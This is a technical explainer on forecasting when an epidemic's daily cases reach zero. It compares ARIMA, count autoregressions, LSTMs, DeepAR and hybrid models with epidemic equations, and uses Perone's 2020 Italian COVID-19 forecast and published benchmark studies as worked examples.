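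Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error: the random innovations, the estimated coefficients, the choice of p, d and q, doubt about whether the model was right for the past, and doubt about whether it will stay right. The standard ARIMA interval includes only the innovations. *Forecasting*, a chapter in a classic time-series text, also treats the coefficients as known exactly, and notes that errors in them seriously affect forecasts only when there are few data points. An epidemic that has lasted six weeks provides few data points, so these errors matter for its forecast.

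The effect of uncertainty in the coefficients is easy to calculate for a random walk with drift. Suppose a series has fallen by an average of 4.95 cases a day over 44 daily changes, each with noise of standard deviation 10. The estimated average fall then has a standard error of 10/√44, or about 1.5 cases a day. Over 20 days, that uncertainty widens the 95% forecast interval from ±88 to about ±106 cases. The 95% range for the slope is about −2 to −7.9 cases a day, so a count of 100 would reach zero in anywhere from 13 to 50 days, even without future noise.

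Uncertainty about the choice of model is larger still. Changing d from 1 to 2 widened the interval from ±88 to ±1,050, and 45 data points are too few to settle which d is right. A forecaster can include some of this uncertainty by simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification* describes generating many artificial versions of the past from the fitted model, fitting a new model to each, and looking at how much the results vary. If the software also chooses p, d and q again each time, the spread also reflects uncertainty about those settings. It still leaves out the chance that no ARIMA model describes the epidemic, or that a school reopening will change its course.

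### Returning from the log scale

If daily innovations have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, or about 10%, the forecast for day 20 has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 on that scale. The forecaster calculates the interval in logarithms and converts its ends back to counts. For the city this gives 37 cases a day, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 89. The interval can't include negative counts, and it extends much further above 37 than below it.

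Converting the central value of a log forecast back to a count gives the median, which needs a correction to give the mean. If the log forecast has mean m and variance v, the median count is e^m and the mean count is e^(m + v/2).

For the city on day 20, v is 0.2 and the mean is about 41, compared with the median of 37. The correction grows with the horizon. On day 93, when the median reaches 1, v is 0.93 and the mean is still about 1.6. The mean falls below 1 on about day 103, or about day 156 if the innovations are 20% instead of 10%. With innovations above about 31%, the mean would never fall, although the median would still halve every 14 days.

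The mean and the median are both valid forecasts, but they suit different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how many patients to expect in total should add up the means, because the sum of the medians is generally not the median of the total. A forecaster who wants the date by which the count is as likely as not to be below 1 should use the median. Many published forecasts don't report which they use, and software commonly returns the median unless the user asks for the mean.

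The rule for the mean also assumes that log innovations accumulate from day to day and are normally distributed. Some of the daily noise in case counts is reporting error that disappears the next day, and a model that treats it as permanent will make both the interval and the gap between mean and median too wide.

### Models for whole numbers

Modeling the logarithm of the counts prevents negative forecasts, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and near the end of an epidemic most days may have a count of zero. Count autoregressions avoid the logarithm. They still predict today's count from recent days, but use a distribution over whole numbers in place of the normally distributed error.

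In the simplest Poisson version, today's expected count is λ(t) = ω + α·y(t−1), where y(t−1) is yesterday's count, and today's count is a random draw from a Poisson distribution with that average. If ω is zero and α is 0.952, the expected count halves every 14 days, as in the city. Simulated daily counts are whole numbers, such as 3, 1 or 0, rather than fractions such as 0.4.

The constant ω represents cases that don't come from yesterday's, such as infected travellers. If ω is only 0.1, or one such case every ten days, the expected count settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.952), or about 2 a day, and never goes lower. If ω is exactly zero, a single day without cases makes the next day's expected count zero, and the simulated epidemic ends for good, even though people infected last week may not have fallen ill yet. Models that predict from a weighted average of the past two weeks avoid this early ending.

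The variance of a Poisson distribution is often too small for epidemic data, because one infected person may pass the disease to ten others or to none. The negative binomial distribution adds a parameter k, which gives it a variance of λ + λ²/k, where λ is the expected count. For an expected count of 37 with k = 10, the standard deviation is about 13, compared with 6 for the Poisson. When the expected count is 1, a negative binomial with k = 1 gives a 50% chance of no cases, compared with 37% for the Poisson. A day with no cases is therefore weaker evidence that the epidemic is over when infections cluster. Negative binomial models need even more data than ARIMA, since k is hard to estimate from a few weeks of counts.

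### Italy, April 2020

Gaetano Perone of the University of Bergamo made the kind of forecast described above in *An ARIMA model to forecast the spread and the final size* (2020), during the first wave of COVID-19 in Italy. Perone used daily new cases for the 45 days from 20 February to 4 April 2020, for the whole country and five regions: Emilia-Romagna, Lombardy, Marche, Tuscany and Veneto. Perone left out Piedmont because its count on 4 April was an outlier.

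Neither the ADF test nor a variant of it rejected a unit root in the daily counts for the national series or four of the regions, but both strongly rejected one after a single round of differencing. In Tuscany, both tests rejected a unit root without differencing. Taken at face value, these results suggested d = 1 for the first five series and d = 0 for Tuscany.

Perone used d = 2 for all six models and chose the settings with the lowest AIC and the lowest mean absolute error, the average size of a model's errors on the data used to fit it. AIC can't be used to compare models with different values of d, and the mean absolute error measures accuracy one day ahead, not five weeks ahead. The national model was ARIMA(4,2,2), with six coefficients fitted to 43 twice-differenced values.

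Only d = 2 would have brought the national forecast to zero on raw counts. Italy had about 124,600 cases by 4 April, an average of roughly 2,800 a day over the 45 days, and a model with d = 0 would have returned to that average. With d = 1 and a constant, the forecast would eventually have risen, because the series began near zero and ended in the thousands, making its average daily change positive. Without the constant, it would have levelled off. With d = 2, the forecast's slope comes from the last few days. According to Perone, cases rose until about day 37 or 38 of the series, so the forecast of zero depended on little more than a week of decline.

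The models passed most of the residual checks. The exceptions were Emilia-Romagna, where the residuals weren't normally distributed, and Lombardy, where they were correlated from day to day. The national model passed all three tests, with a Ljung-Box p-value of 0.30.

Perone forecast that new cases nationally would fall to near zero in at least 38 days, by 12 May, and that the final total would be 194,000 to 206,000. Perone calls these dates inflection points, although the inflection point of a running total is normally the day when new cases peak. The national date and total are consistent with each other. A total in that range leaves between 69,000 and 81,000 cases after 4 April, which is about what a straight-line decline to zero over 38 days would produce if it started at 3,700 to 4,300 cases a day.

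Perone gave each date as a single day and attached no probability to the range for the total. The national model missed by 334 cases on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 420 if the errors are normal. If these errors accumulated as in a random walk with a known slope, the 95% interval for new cases on 12 May would be about ±5,100. This is a rough estimate, because the model's actual interval depends on its six coefficients.

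In Marche, for example, the forecast date depended heavily on the choice of model. The best model by Perone's criteria, ARIMA(0,2,2), put the region near zero after only 12 days, on 16 April. Perone judged that this wasn't a conservative estimate and averaged it with the second-best model's forecast to get 40 days. The second model must therefore have given 68 days, or 11 June. The two models fitted the same 45 counts about equally well but disagreed by eight weeks, which the average hides. The paper's summary table lists the 40-day average with the date from the 12-day forecast, 16 April. Forty days after 4 April is 14 May.

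By 1 May, the official count was above the top of Perone's range, 11 days before the forecast date. Global Times' *Italy sees highest daily coronavirus recoveries, death toll at 27,967* (2020) gives 205,463 cases on 30 April, and the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, situation report update at 1 May 2020 18.00* (2020) gives 207,428 a day later. On 12 May, Italy reported 1,402 new cases, up from 744 the day before. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, bollettino 12 maggio*, 419 of the 1,402 were older cases from Lombardy that were added to the national count late, which leaves 983.

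| Date in 2020 | New cases reported | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 1,872 | 205,463 |
| 12 May | 1,402 | 221,216 |
| 13 May | 888 | 222,104 |
| 1 June | 178 | 233,197 |
| 14 July | 114 | 243,344 |

The figures for 13 May come from the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19* (2020), an archived web page, and those for 1 June come from Medical Xpress' *Italy records fewest new virus cases since February* (2020). The 1 June count was a Monday figure, and the previous three days had 516, 416 and 355 cases. The July count comes from the Italian news agency ANSA (2020). Italy recorded another 22,000 cases between the date when they were forecast to be near zero and 14 July.

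Italy's case count on 12 May was 7% above the top of Perone's forecast range. That percentage understates the miss, because more than half of those cases had already been recorded when Perone made the forecast. The top of the range allowed for 81,000 more cases, but Italy recorded about 97,000 by 12 May and 124,000 by 4 August.

Some regional forecasts were too high and others too low. Veneto had 17,579 cases by 27 April (Italian Civil Protection Department, 2020), already above its forecast maximum five days before its forecast date. *Epidemia COVID-19, Aggiornamento nazionale* (Riccardo, Andrianou et al., 2020), a bulletin from Italy's national health institute, gives the totals for 4 August.

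| Area | Forecast date near zero | Forecast final total | Total on 4 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emilia-Romagna | 16 May | 32,600–33,400 | 29,808 |
| Lombardy | 6 May | 77,000–80,000 | 96,362 |
| Marche | 14 May (40-day average) | 6,300–7,100 | 6,889 |
| Tuscany | 30 May | 14,400–15,200 | 10,280 |
| Veneto | 2 May | 15,300–16,000 | 20,258 |
| Italy | 12 May | 194,000–206,000 | 248,343 |

Only the total for Marche fell within its range, and even there the 12-day date was wrong, since the region added more than 700 cases after 27 April. Lombardy and Veneto ended 20% and 27% above their maximums, and Tuscany ended 29% below its minimum. A straight line drawn from about a week of noisy decline can be too steep or too shallow, and in Tuscany it was apparently much too shallow.

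A constant percentage fall would have described May better. New cases fell from 1,872 on 30 April to 888 on 13 May, a halving time of roughly 12 days, though this is a rough estimate because it uses single days' counts. If cases had kept falling at that rate after 13 May, there would have been about 300 on 1 June, between the 178 reported that day and the four-day average of 366. There would have been about 25 on 14 July, when Italy reported 114, and the expected count would have fallen below 1 in early September.

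By then the decline had stopped. The Italian Ministry of Health's *COVID-19 weekly monitoring report* (21 July 2020) put the reproduction number at 1.01 and described new cases as slightly up. Riccardo and colleagues counted 1,815 cases in the week from 27 July to 2 August, about 260 a day, and wrote that the epidemic was gradually getting worse. They pointed to local outbreaks, cases caught abroad after the borders reopened, and wider screening, which found infections that would have gone unrecorded in March.

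Perone had called the April results a rough guide that needed updating. He noted that they depended heavily on past values and that continued restrictions might reduce the final size of the epidemic. The counts up to 4 April came from a country under increasingly strict lockdown, so they contained no information about what would happen when the lockdown ended, and changing p, d and q couldn't have added any.

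## Fitting a recurrent network and extending it to zero

The path of an ARIMA forecast depends on a few settings that anyone can look up. An LSTM has hundreds or thousands of fitted numbers, and no single one determines its path after the last data point. Two LSTMs can fit the invented city's 45 counts about equally well, even though one then levels off at 42 cases a day and the other crosses zero in about 32 days.

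### Inside the cell

A recurrent network reads a series one value at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. During training, the software traces each forecast error back through the series to calculate how much to adjust each weight. In a plain recurrent network, each day further back multiplies this error signal by roughly the same factor. After 30 days, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the signal to about a thousandth of its size, while a factor of 1.2 increases it more than 200-fold. Either way, the network can't learn well from distant days. *Fundamentals of Recurrent Neural Network (RNN) and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network* (2018) describes the LSTM cell as the most effective solution to this problem at the time.

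An LSTM adds a memory, called the cell state, and three gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information passes through. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2020) give the standard equations in *An Improved Method for the Fitting and Prediction*, a study of COVID-19 counts. In the table, x(t) is the rescaled count on day t, h is the hidden state and c is the cell state. Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

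| Step | Equation | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f(t) = σ(Wf·[h(t−1), x(t)] + bf) | How much of the old memory to keep: 0 erases it, 1 keeps it all |
| Input gate | i(t) = σ(Wi·[h(t−1), x(t)] + bi) | How much new information to store |
| Candidate | c̃(t) = tanh(Wc·[h(t−1), x(t)] + bc) | The new information, from today's count and yesterday's hidden state |
| Cell state | c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·c̃(t) | The kept part of the old memory plus the stored part of the new |
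| Output gate | o(t) = σ(Wo·[h(t−1), x(t)] + bo) | How much of the memory to use today |
| Hidden state | h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t)) | The result, always between −1 and 1 |

The cell-state equation solves the training problem. When the forget gate is close to 1, old memory passes to the next day almost unchanged, and the error signal passes back almost unchanged too. If the gate stays at 0.95, half of a memory remains after about 14 days. After the last day of input, a final layer computes the forecast as a weighted sum of the hidden state's values plus a constant.

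### From 45 counts to a forecast

The forecaster first cuts the series into windows. For each window of seven daily counts, the target is the count on the eighth day, so the city's 45 days give 38 windows. Most counts appear in eight examples, as input or target, so the 38 windows hold much less information than 38 separate examples would. Longer windows leave fewer examples. Yan and colleagues used windows of up to 21 days because the incubation period of COVID-19 can last 14 days, and 21-day windows would leave the city with 24 examples.

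The next step is to rescale the counts, because LSTMs are sensitive to the size of their inputs. The usual method sets the smallest count to 0 and the largest to 1. For the city, 100 cases become 0 and 883 become 1, so zero cases become −0.128. In some networks, the last layer restricts its output to between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never fall below 100 cases a day. A plain weighted sum avoids that limit, but the decline below 100 cases still lies outside the range of the training data. Yan and colleagues warn about the same problem in growing epidemics, where new counts soon exceed the old maximum, and advise setting the maximum by hand. For a declining epidemic, the forecaster should set the minimum to zero cases by hand.

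Training starts from random weights. The software forecasts the target of each window, measures the squared error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. One pass through all the windows is an epoch. In a study of hemorrhagic fever, Zhang and colleagues tried eight network sizes from 4 to 256 units, three training algorithms and four training lengths from 200 to 1,000 epochs. They kept the combination with the lowest error on validation data, which are counts not used in training.

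Early stopping uses validation data in a similar way. The forecaster holds back the latest windows and stops training when the error on them no longer falls. If the city's last eight windows are held back, the remaining 30 contain no target below 149 cases, so the network does not train on the lowest counts, which matter most for a forecast of zero. A common fix is to record the best number of epochs, then retrain on all 38 windows for that many epochs.

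One way to forecast several days ahead is recursively, using each prediction as an input to the next. In *Transfer-Recursive-Ensemble Learning for Multi-Day COVID-19 Prediction in India using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), a simpler relative of the LSTM uses days 1 to 4 to predict day 5, then days 2 to 5, including its own prediction, to predict day 6. The study forecast only seven days ahead but notes that the loop can run for any number of days. *Short-Term Forecasting COVID-19 Cases In Turkey Using Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020) used the same loop with an LSTM. With a seven-day window, from the eighth day ahead onward, all the inputs are themselves forecasts.

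The direct method predicts all the days at once. *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (2021) uses networks that predict the next four values from the past six. This avoids feeding forecast errors back into the network, but each training window needs more data. The city's 45 counts give 25 windows if the network predicts 14 days at once, and only nine if it predicts 30. Predicting 93 days at once would take 100 days of data for a single window, and many more for training. A forecast that runs to zero is therefore nearly always recursive.

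Whether recursion reduces accuracy depends partly on how many weeks it runs. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, forecast weekly cases of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures up to four weeks ahead. A network that fed simulated counts back in was at least as accurate at four weeks as a transformer network that predicted each week directly. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) found that tree-based models, which are not neural networks, predicted a respiratory virus well one week ahead across American states but deteriorated when they used their own predictions as input for many weeks.

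### More weights than observations

Four of the six equations have weights. In a cell with n units and one input, each of the four has n² weights for the hidden state, n for the day's count and n constants, so the cell has 4(n² + 2n) fitted numbers. That is 320 for 8 units, 4,352 for 32 and 16,896 for 64. The final layer adds n + 1 more. With 38 training windows, the smallest cell has about eight fitted numbers per window and the largest about 445. Perone's ARIMA model for Italy had six coefficients for 43 values.

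Published studies have used networks this large on short series. The Turkish study fitted a 32-unit network to 59 days of data. Zhang and colleagues' selection procedure gave 64 units for a monthly series with only 72 counts for fitting, though they warn that even 8 units may overfit so little data, meaning that the model matches the noise in its training data along with the pattern.

A network with many weights can still avoid overfitting, because training starts from small weights and early stopping can end it before the network fits the noise. The usual sign of overfitting is that the training error keeps falling while the validation error starts to rise. For counts, comparing the training error with Poisson noise gives another rough check. That noise is about 17 cases in the city's 38 targets, and real counts vary more. If the network's typical training error is only 5 cases, it has fitted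 noise that will not recur.

Choosing among many networks has a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues' options give 96 combinations, and with eight validation days, the lowest error among them will depend a good deal on luck. *Data-Driven Forecasting of High-Dimensional Chaotic Systems with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2018) also notes that larger hidden states are more prone to overfitting. For a short epidemic series, a forecaster should choose a small network in advance and change little afterwards.

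Huang simulated counts from a known rule to measure how much data a flexible network needs. The networks had no recurrent memory, but they also had to learn a rule from a single series of counts. With 250 observations, the network's average squared error in the logarithm of the expected count was 0.170, against 0.104 for a simple regression that assumed the wrong shape. With 500 observations, the errors were 0.041 for the network and 0.101 for the regression. The simulation favoured the network, because a network of this type could represent the true rule exactly. Even so, it had the larger error at 250 observations, which is more than five times as many as the city has.

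### Different seeds, different forecasts

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the windows, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights and different forecasts. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on weekly American data on influenza-like illness and compared runs with different seeds. On average the forecast peak came three weeks late, but the standard deviation between runs was about 12 weeks, so a single run could have looked excellent or been wrong by a whole season.

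Studies differ in how they handle variation between training runs. Huang averaged three runs, and hydrologists who use LSTMs to predict river flow have averaged five or ten. In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 forecasting models on 40 epidemic datasets with one fixed seed, which makes the results reproducible but can't show how much they depend on the seed.

To forecast when the epidemic will reach zero, the forecaster should train at least ten networks that differ only in the random seed and plot every path. The spread of the paths is a lower bound on the uncertainty. It reflects how much the forecast depends on the seed, but not the possible error from noise in the 45 counts that every network was trained on.

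### After the last count

In recursive forecasting, each day's forecast becomes an input to the next, so a small error in the learned rule affects every later forecast. The city's true rule is that tomorrow's expected count is 95.2% of today's. Suppose one network has learned something close to "94% of today's count plus 2.5 cases" and another "96% of today's count minus 1.5". Real networks learn more complicated rules, but over a narrow range of counts they may behave much like these. Over the whole training period, both rules miss the next day's expected count by no more than about five cases, while random variation is between 10 and 25, so the data can't show which rule is better.

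| Days ahead | True expected count | 94% plus 2.5 | 96% minus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| 14 | 50 | 66 | 40 |
| 30 | 23 | 51 | 3 |
| 60 | 5 | 43 | −26 |
| 93 | 1 | 42 | −34 |

The rule "94% plus 2.5" levels off at 2.5/0.06 ≈ 42 cases a day, where the 6% daily loss equals the 2.5 added cases. The rule "96% minus 1.5" crosses zero on day 32 and levels off at about −38. Averaging the two paths gives about 4 cases a day on day 93, which looks like an epidemic nearing its end but matches neither network's forecast. Counting how many runs level off above zero and how many turn negative is more informative than averaging them.

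If the training data include the start of the epidemic, zero is within their range, but most of the low counts come from the early weeks, when cases were about to rise. Once a recursive forecast becomes low and flat, the most similar training windows may be those from just before the growth, so the forecast may turn upward.

An LSTM's output is also bounded. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) explains that each number in the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the forecast can't exceed a maximum set by the absolute values of the final layer's weights. The same arithmetic gives a minimum. If training leaves that minimum above the rescaled value of zero cases, no input can bring the forecast to zero.

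In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) measured such a limit in five LSTMs trained on weather and river flow in 196 Swiss river basins. The highest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, measured as a depth of water over the basin, but the most the networks could predict averaged 73 mm a day. When Baste and colleagues replaced the rainfall on very wet days with rarer but plausible amounts, the highest prediction was 60 mm a day, and even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not raise it. In the one-day tests, the gates kept most of the extra rain out of the memory.

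This experiment concerned the highest flows. Baste and colleagues suggest that levelling off is less of a problem for low flows, which level off naturally. Their result therefore shows that an LSTM can be unable to reproduce values from its own training data, but not that epidemic forecasts stop above zero.

Controlled tests of LSTMs on epidemics that end are hard to find, but some studies report related failures. Yan and colleagues found that an ordinary LSTM predicted too many new cases late in the epidemic in badly affected regions. Even their improved network forecast that the running total in Tianjin would fall from 188 on 11 April 2020 to 186 the next day, which could happen only if officials corrected the total.

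Su and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they simulated an epidemic in which transmission varied in a regular cycle, causing repeated waves. The LSTM's forecast flattened near zero and missed all the later waves, so someone who had only that forecast would have concluded that the epidemic was over.

A forecast can also reach zero because of a model setting. *COVID-19 Time-series Prediction by Joint Dictionary Learning and Online NMF* (2020) used a different method that also took its own output as input. When the researchers strengthened a penalty that favours simple solutions, the forecasts varied less between runs but dropped to zero right after the last data point, which the researchers called absurd. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence for the date when an epidemic will reach zero.

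Forecasts can also fail when conditions change. In *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), an LSTM closely reproduced a signal from a simulated physical system during the training period. Then the outside force driving the system changed, and the network began taking its own predictions as input. Its predictions moved steadily away from the data. Because both changes began at the same time, the experiment can't separate their effects. They may well coincide in a real epidemic too, for example when a lockdown ends soon after the last day of data.

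### Working with ratios

One partial remedy is to have the network predict the logarithms of the counts, as Yan and colleagues did when recent values varied strongly. Their goodness-of-fit score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for Hubei, from 0.38 to 0.65 for Zhejiang and from 0.23 to 0.37 for Henan. The score compares the variation in the fitted curve with the variation in the data, so a higher value doesn't always mean a closer fit. It also covers only past data.

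Training the network on daily changes in the logarithm works better. In the city these changes are close to −0.05 every day, whether there are 800 cases or 100, so a forecast of 10 cases a day doesn't require inputs outside the training range. A network that has learned to repeat −0.05 gives the same 93-day forecast as ARIMA with d = 1 and a constant, fitted to logarithms, and has the same difficulty with days without cases.

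### Other places and earlier epidemics

More training data can come from other places. Kratzert and colleagues compared LSTMs trained separately on each of 531 American river basins with a single LSTM trained on all of them. The single network was more accurate overall, and its accuracy kept rising as they added basins. Traditional river models, by contrast, did best when calibrated to one basin. Training on many basins also raised the limit on the network's output. In the test period, only 10 observed flows exceeded the joint network's limit, while more than 6,000 exceeded the limit of the network trained on their own basin. The joint network was less accurate in some basins, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which ones.

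Huang's Japanese data suggest that this may help most when cases are few. Amebiasis, one of the four diseases, had been declining since 2016, and 78% of its weekly prefecture counts were zero. In the fitted network, doubling a prefecture's own past counts raised its expected count by only 7%, while doubling the national level raised it by 98%. When a place reports mostly zeros, its past counts provide little information about next week's count.

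Training jointly on 20 cities with 45 days each would give 760 windows, but if the cities are all in the same wave and under the same restrictions, they provide far fewer than 20 independent examples. Shared shocks also affect the forecasts. Huang's network treated the prefectures as independent given their past, and its 95% intervals for the national total one week ahead contained the actual total in only 81% to 92% of weeks, partly because reporting fell everywhere during public holidays. Most importantly, the other places must include some where the epidemic has already ended, or the network will still have no examples of the last stage.

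Pretraining on an earlier epidemic that ran to its end provides such examples. The forecaster then continues training the network on the current epidemic, as a Chinese team did in early 2020 after pretraining on data from the 2003 SARS epidemic. The earlier series contains a complete decline, but the network also learns how fast that disease declined under the measures of that time, and 45 new counts may not be enough to correct this. A newer option is to pretrain on large collections of general time series. Panja and colleagues tested two models pretrained this way, Chronos-2 and TimesFM.

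### Networks that predict a distribution of counts

An ordinary LSTM produces one number per day, which can be negative or a fraction. *DeepAR*, a method that Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) of Amazon developed for retail sales, instead uses an LSTM to predict the mean and spread of a probability distribution for the next value. For counts, it uses the negative binomial. To keep the mean positive, the network passes its raw output z through log(1 + e^z), which approaches zero as z falls but never reaches it.

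To forecast, the software draws a random count from the predicted distribution, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. Each full run gives one possible future in whole numbers. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 of these futures for each forecast and took the prediction interval from their spread. They trained one network on all their series together, dividing each series by 1 plus its average so that series with large and small values could share the same weights.

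The evidence for the count output is good where there are many series. For monthly sales of 1,046 car parts, a network's average loss was 19% higher than the best earlier method's with a normal output distribution and 1% lower with a negative binomial. Salinas and colleagues also saw no harm from training on real values and forecasting from sampled ones. But that test had about 35,000 training examples and covered forecasts only eight months ahead.

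Huang's network, which also used a negative binomial, predicted the frequency of zeros accurately. In one-week-ahead forecasts for syphilis, it gave a zero count in a prefecture an average probability of 45.6%, and 45.1% of the counts were actually zero. DeepAR did worse than a simple negative binomial regression on all four diseases, although Huang used a compact version with default settings.

A count output prevents negative forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecast fall. Suppose DeepAR takes the city's last seven days as its input, which average 117 cases and give a scaling factor of 118. For an expected count of 100, z has to be about 0.3, and for an expected count of 1 it has to be about −4.8. If no training window contained a decline that large relative to its starting level, the network has no examples from which to learn such a value, and the simulated paths may level off at 40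 cases a day.

The simulated paths also have no point after which new cases are impossible. Because the mean is always positive, a path with no cases for three weeks can still produce one the next day, as in a count autoregression with a constant. This is wrong for an isolated city where nobody is still infected.

### Networks with epidemic equations

A hybrid model combines a network with equations for how infection spreads, which usually divide the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. New infections depend on contact between susceptible and infected people, and infected people recover at a fixed or slowly changing rate. The recovery rate limits how fast the number of infected people can fall. If people stay infectious for five days on average, that number can't halve in less than about 3.5 days, even if transmission stops. A straight-line forecast breaks this limit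 just before it reaches zero, when the last five cases disappear in one day.

Su and colleagues tested several ways to build such a hybrid and found that most fail. Their most basic network learned how quickly the three groups change, using only the first fifth of a simulated epidemic. It matched the training period almost exactly but went wrong afterwards, even though it had data on all three groups and the researchers ruled out negative values. Penalising the network for breaking the equations worked well on a simple simulated epidemic, even when the network had data only on the infected. When immunity wore off, the same method needed data on all three groups, which health departments don't have.

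They also placed networks inside the equations to learn the rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity. This worked on simulated data but failed on several seasons of real data on influenza-like illness, because different combinations of rates can produce the same curve of infections. In the city, cases could be falling because many people are immune or because people are avoiding contact. The past counts would look the same, but if people resume contact, the decline may continue in the first case and reverse in the second.

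The method they recommend, EpiNode, splits the series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, and uses these to guide networks that set the three rates within realistic limits. The equations then turn the rates into a forecast. On the influenza data, its typical error was 0.0093, compared with 0.0224 for an LSTM. Two versions of an older hybrid had errors of 0.0302 and 0.0425, so adding equations made them less accurate than the plain LSTM. EpiNode was less accurate in regions with irregular seasons.

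Baste and colleagues found a similar trade-off for rivers. Their hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a water-balance model, was slightly less accurate than the plain LSTM on ordinary test data. But its predictions kept rising with rainfall and reached 144 mm a day, while the plain LSTM's stopped at 60.

EpiNode still has to assume how the trend will continue. It extends the trend as a straight line fitted to the last data points, much as an ARIMA model with d = 2 does, although its equations keep the result from turning negative. It gives a single curve without a prediction interval and does not account for new restrictions or the lifting of existing ones. Its equations also describe shares of a population, not whole people. Its smallest typical error, on simulated data, was 0.0022 of the population, or 2,200 people in a city of a million, so its accuracy scores are a poor guide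 to how well it would forecast the last few cases.

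## Which model has forecast epidemics better

Neither ARIMA nor LSTM models have consistently forecast epidemics better in published comparisons. The result depends mostly on how many counts the models were trained on and how far ahead they forecast. Nearly all the tests cover forecasts of only a few days or weeks, and none measures how accurately the models predict when an epidemic will reach zero.

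### One step ahead and a year ahead

Zhang and colleagues fitted both models to China's hemorrhagic fever counts from 2013 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. In one test, they forecast only the next month, week or day, then refitted the models with the actual count before forecasting again. In the other, they forecast all of 2019 at once. The table gives the typical error in cases (root mean squared error, or RMSE).

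| Data | Counts for fitting | ARIMA, next step | LSTM, next step | ARIMA, whole year | LSTM, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 72 | 108 | 248 | 206 | 355 |
| Weekly | about 310 | 31 | 36 | 60 | 54 |
| Daily | about 2,200 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 13.2 |

For next-step forecasts, ARIMA was much more accurate than the LSTM on 72 monthly counts, slightly more accurate on weekly counts and less accurate on daily ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's need for data and its ability to follow irregular changes. If the reports followed a weekly cycle, that may also help explain the daily result. The LSTM's shortest input window was seven days, while the daily ARIMA model had no term for the same weekday a week earlier, so only the LSTM could easily reproduce such a cycle.

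On daily data, the LSTM's error was 38% lower than ARIMA's when forecasting one day ahead, but only 7% lower when forecasting the whole year. On weekly data, the LSTM had the lower typical error over the year, but its average percentage error was 33%, compared with 18% for ARIMA. Percentage errors give more weight to weeks with few cases, so the LSTM probably did worse when cases were low, as they are at the end of an epidemic.

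ARIMA's good year-ahead results on monthly data don't carry over to a new epidemic. Hemorrhagic fever returns every year, with one peak in autumn and winter and a smaller one in spring and summer, so the seasonal ARIMA model can start from the same month of the previous year. The invented city has no data from a previous year for the model to use.

The forecast horizon matters even within a single month. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of American outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness in ten regions, each with about 1,000 weeks of data. The table gives the mean squared error.

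| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 |
| LSTM, recursive | 0.121 | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.829 |
| LSTM, all four weeks at once | 0.145 | 0.350 | 0.564 | 0.735 |

ARIMA and the direct LSTM were equally accurate one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, ARIMA's squared error was 2.7 times the direct LSTM's, and ARIMA did only slightly better than a forecast of the historical average. The recursive LSTM was the best of the three at one week but was less accurate than the direct version from the second week on. This is a concern for forecasts of when an epidemic will reach zero, which nearly always have to be recursive.

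These LSTMs were trained on many earlier flu seasons from the regions they forecast. When Jafari and colleagues tested an LSTM on regions outside its training data, its average squared error over the four weeks was 0.609, compared with 0.449 for the direct LSTM on regions in its training data.

### Outbreaks that were nearly over

*Model-based analysis of the incidence trends and transmission dynamics of COVID-19* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the test closest to the city's situation. They used daily cases from four Chinese cities with Omicron outbreaks in 2022 to forecast the following seven days, when the outbreaks were in decline. They fitted ARIMA, an LSTM and a transmission model that divides the population into nine groups, such as susceptible, quarantined and recovered. The last three columns give the typical error in cases a day.

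| City | Days for fitting | ARIMA setting | ARIMA | LSTM | Transmission model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 61 | (0,2,1) | 3,638 | 730 | 1,782 |
| Chengdu | 21 | (1,3,0) | 688 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Sanya | 34 | (1,2,0) | 59 | 14 | 18 |
| Beihai | 24 | (2,2,0) | 14.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

ARIMA had the largest error in every city, largely because of the d values in the table. Its forecasts follow a parabola when d = 3, as in Chengdu, rather than the straight line they follow when d = 2. The error of 688 there is more than three times the outbreak's estimated peak of 188 cases a day, so at least some forecasts must have been far outside the possible range. Ma and colleagues report that ARIMA easily produced negative forecasts on falling series, and they replaced these forecasts with zeros in their charts. They didn't include an ARIMA model fitted to logarithms.

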